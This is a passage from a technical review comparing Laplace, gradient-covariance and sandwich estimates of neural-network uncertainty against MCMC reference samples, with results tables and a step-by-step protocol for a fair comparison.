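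They repeated this with DistilBERT, a small language model, which they trained to sort newsgroup posts into 20 topics. They computed G for the 15,380 parameters of the last layer from 200 posts on one broad subject, and compared the resulting uncertainties with those from a reference G that pooled the subjects. The rank correlation with the reference, which is 1 when both order the test posts identically, was 0.920 to 0.962 for single subjects, 0.979 for the identity matrix and 0.984 for 200 representative posts.

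This comparison favors the identity because the reference was itself the identity in most directions. A matrix from 200 posts can cover at most 200 of the 15,380 directions, the pooled posts were still far fewer than the parameters, and the prior precision was 1. The experiment supports the warning about unrepresentative data, but it doesn't show that the identity is close to the true covariance.

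The tests against HMC used problems small enough to sample. Grünefeld and colleagues computed the variance of the predicted probability, or of the output in regression, across the HMC draws for each input, then correlated these variances with the estimates. The table gives the rank correlation, with the ordinary correlation in brackets. They did not report Laplace results for the problems with more than two classes.

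| Problem | Identity covariance | Laplace estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Two classes, straight boundary | 0.99 (0.95) | 0.99 (0.95) |
| Two classes, diagonally opposite corners (XOR) | 0.68 (0.65) | 0.70 (0.68) |
| Two classes, rings | 0.44 (0.86) | 0.46 (0.86) |
| Several classes, clusters | 0.97 (0.86) | – |
| Several classes, spirals | 0.91 (0.76) | – |
| Several classes, rings | 0.97 (0.88) | – |
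| Regression, linear, 2 parameters | 0.99 (0.98) | 1.00 (1.00) |
| Regression, nonlinear, 97 parameters | 0.81 (0.73) | 0.97 (0.93) |

The regression rows are more informative than the classification rows. For the nonlinear regression network, whose curvatures range from 1.0 to 14,648, the Laplace estimate ranked the inputs almost perfectly, while the identity estimate did clearly worse. In classification, the two did equally well or equally badly. This may be because the factor p(1 − p) dominates both estimates, as it probably did in the comparisons by Nilsen's group. That explanation is more likely than Grünefeld and colleagues' conclusion that curvature is negligible there.

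Like the weather forecast scores, these correlations test the ranking of the inputs, not the size of the error bars. The identity estimate has no absolute size because the method doesn't set the multiple. The Laplace estimate has an absolute size, but the paper doesn't compare it with HMC's.

A second comparison, of the average of p(1 − p) over the posterior, is a harder test of the Gaussian's shape. This average measures label noise. The Laplace version had an ordinary correlation with HMC of only 0.08 on XOR and 0.19 on the rings, while the fitted network alone gave 0.76 and 0.95. This looks like the underfitting described in the previous section. *Riemannian Laplace approximations for Bayesian neural networks* (2023) likewise reports that samples from the Laplace Gaussian usually predict poorly, even for small models.

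Finally, they varied the size of the network on the two-class rings from 12 parameters to about a million. The identity's rank correlation with HMC was 0.97 for the smallest network, fell to 0.66 at 17,412 parameters and rose to 0.87 for the largest. They take the recovery as support for using the identity in language models. That is plausible, but they give no R̂ values for the HMC runs, and the experience of Izmailov and colleagues suggests that convergence is far from certain at a million parameters. A further study went up to 67 million parameters and found rank correlations of at least 0.96, but its reference was a variational Gaussian with independent parameters, which already makes some of the same approximations as the identity.

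The question-answering scores mentioned at the start, where 0.5 is chance, came from four language models with up to 14 billion parameters. The table shows the score for each signal separately. "Self-assessment" means asking the model how likely its own answer is to be correct.

| Signal | TruthfulQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| Squared gradient length | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Label-noise estimate p(1 − p) | 0.60 | 0.60 |
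| Both together | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Self-assessment | 0.55 | 0.69 |

Most of the signal came from the noise estimate, which needs no covariance. Adding the gradient length improved the TruthfulQA score by a statistically significant 0.03 or so, but made no reliable difference on TriviaQA. A rule that used only the gradient length and was fitted on three of the models did no better than chance on the fourth, because each model has its own unknown scale.

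### The missing test of G and the sandwich

No published study appears to compare the gradient-covariance or sandwich estimate of a neural network's parameters directly with MCMC. Grünefeld and colleagues computed G in their partial-data experiments but did not run HMC there. Gibson and colleagues ran both a sandwich-based method and MCMC on a small regression network, but compared how often their intervals covered the true function. The closest test is the logistic regression by Mishkin and colleagues, where a full matrix built from gradient outer products was much further from the best Gaussian than one built from the Hessian.

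For simple models, we can work out the result of such a test. In the 100-example regression with a residual variance of 0.25, a long MCMC run with a flat prior would give the Laplace variance, which is a quarter of the gradient-covariance estimate and four times the sandwich estimate. MCMC samples the posterior of the model as written, including its wrong noise variance.

MCMC is therefore the wrong reference for the sandwich, which estimates how the fit varies over repeated datasets. The two might disagree because the model is misspecified, as in this example, or because the sandwich is inaccurate. The appropriate test is to refit the network from the same starting point on resampled or freshly simulated data.

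### A fair comparison

A comparison with MCMC needs both methods to describe the same distribution, and several ordinary choices in training prevent this.

1. Fix one posterior. The sampler and the Gaussian need the same prior precision, the same noise variance and the same summed loss. They also need the same temperature. Marek, Paige and Izmailov (2024), in *Can a Confident Prior Replace a Cold Posterior?*, explain that many samplers raise the posterior to a power 1/T with T below 1, because this improves accuracy on image data. With T = 0.1, a Gaussian posterior has standard deviations about a third as wide, and a correct Laplace estimate at T = 1 would look three times too wide. Random changes to the training images, such as crops and flips, also alter the likelihood, so the comparison should leave them out.
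2. Fix the parameterisation. *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026) notes that the Laplace covariance changes when we describe the same model with different parameters. In the example of 100 coin tosses, a Gaussian for the logit gave nearly the exact 95% interval of 0.604 to 0.781, but a Gaussian for the probability itself gives 0.610 to 0.790. The exact posterior describes the same beliefs either way, as long as we convert the prior too.
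3. Train to a minimum of exactly this posterior and start several chains there, with small random displacements.
4. Keep the chains in one basin. Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, sample around a trained network by replacing the prior with a Gaussian of precision γ centred on the fitted weights. For testing a covariance, it is safer to keep the original prior and add (γ/2)‖θ − θ̂‖² to E, because θ̂ then remains the minimum. The Gaussian must include the same term, so its covariance becomes (N·H + (δ + γ)I)⁻¹. In directions that the data don't constrain, both methods then return about 1/(δ + γ), and agreement there is no evidence for either.
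5. Check R̂ for the weights as well as the predictions, now that all the chains should be in one place. As a test of the sampler itself, run it on the last layer of a regression network with the other layers fixed. The posterior there is exactly Gaussian, so any difference from the formula is the sampler's error.
6. Compare sizes. Compute the ratio of the two standard deviations along the eigenvectors of H, from the steepest to the flattest, and compare the correlations between parameters. With 200 independent draws, each standard deviation is accurate to about 5%, which is enough to detect the 22% gap that Nilsen's group found between the gradient-covariance and Laplace error bars on digits.
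7. Compare prediction variances, on familiar and unfamiliar inputs separately.

The last step should report three variances for each prediction: φᵀΣφ with the estimated covariance, φᵀΣφ with the covariance of the MCMC draws, and the variance of the network's outputs over those draws. A gap between the first two comes from the difference between the covariances, and a gap between the last two comes from treating the network as linear.

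In the positive half of the product model, the MCMC draws give the prediction a standard deviation of 0.10. The delta method gives 0.27 with the exact covariance, which is almost three times too wide, and 0.10 with the Laplace covariance, even though the Laplace covariance is wrong for the weights. The exact covariance gives too wide an error bar because the draws follow a curved valley, where a and b change but their product does not, and a covariance matrix can only describe that curve as scatter around a straight line. An estimate of the parameter covariance can therefore match the MCMC covariance poorly and still give a better error bar when used in the delta method.
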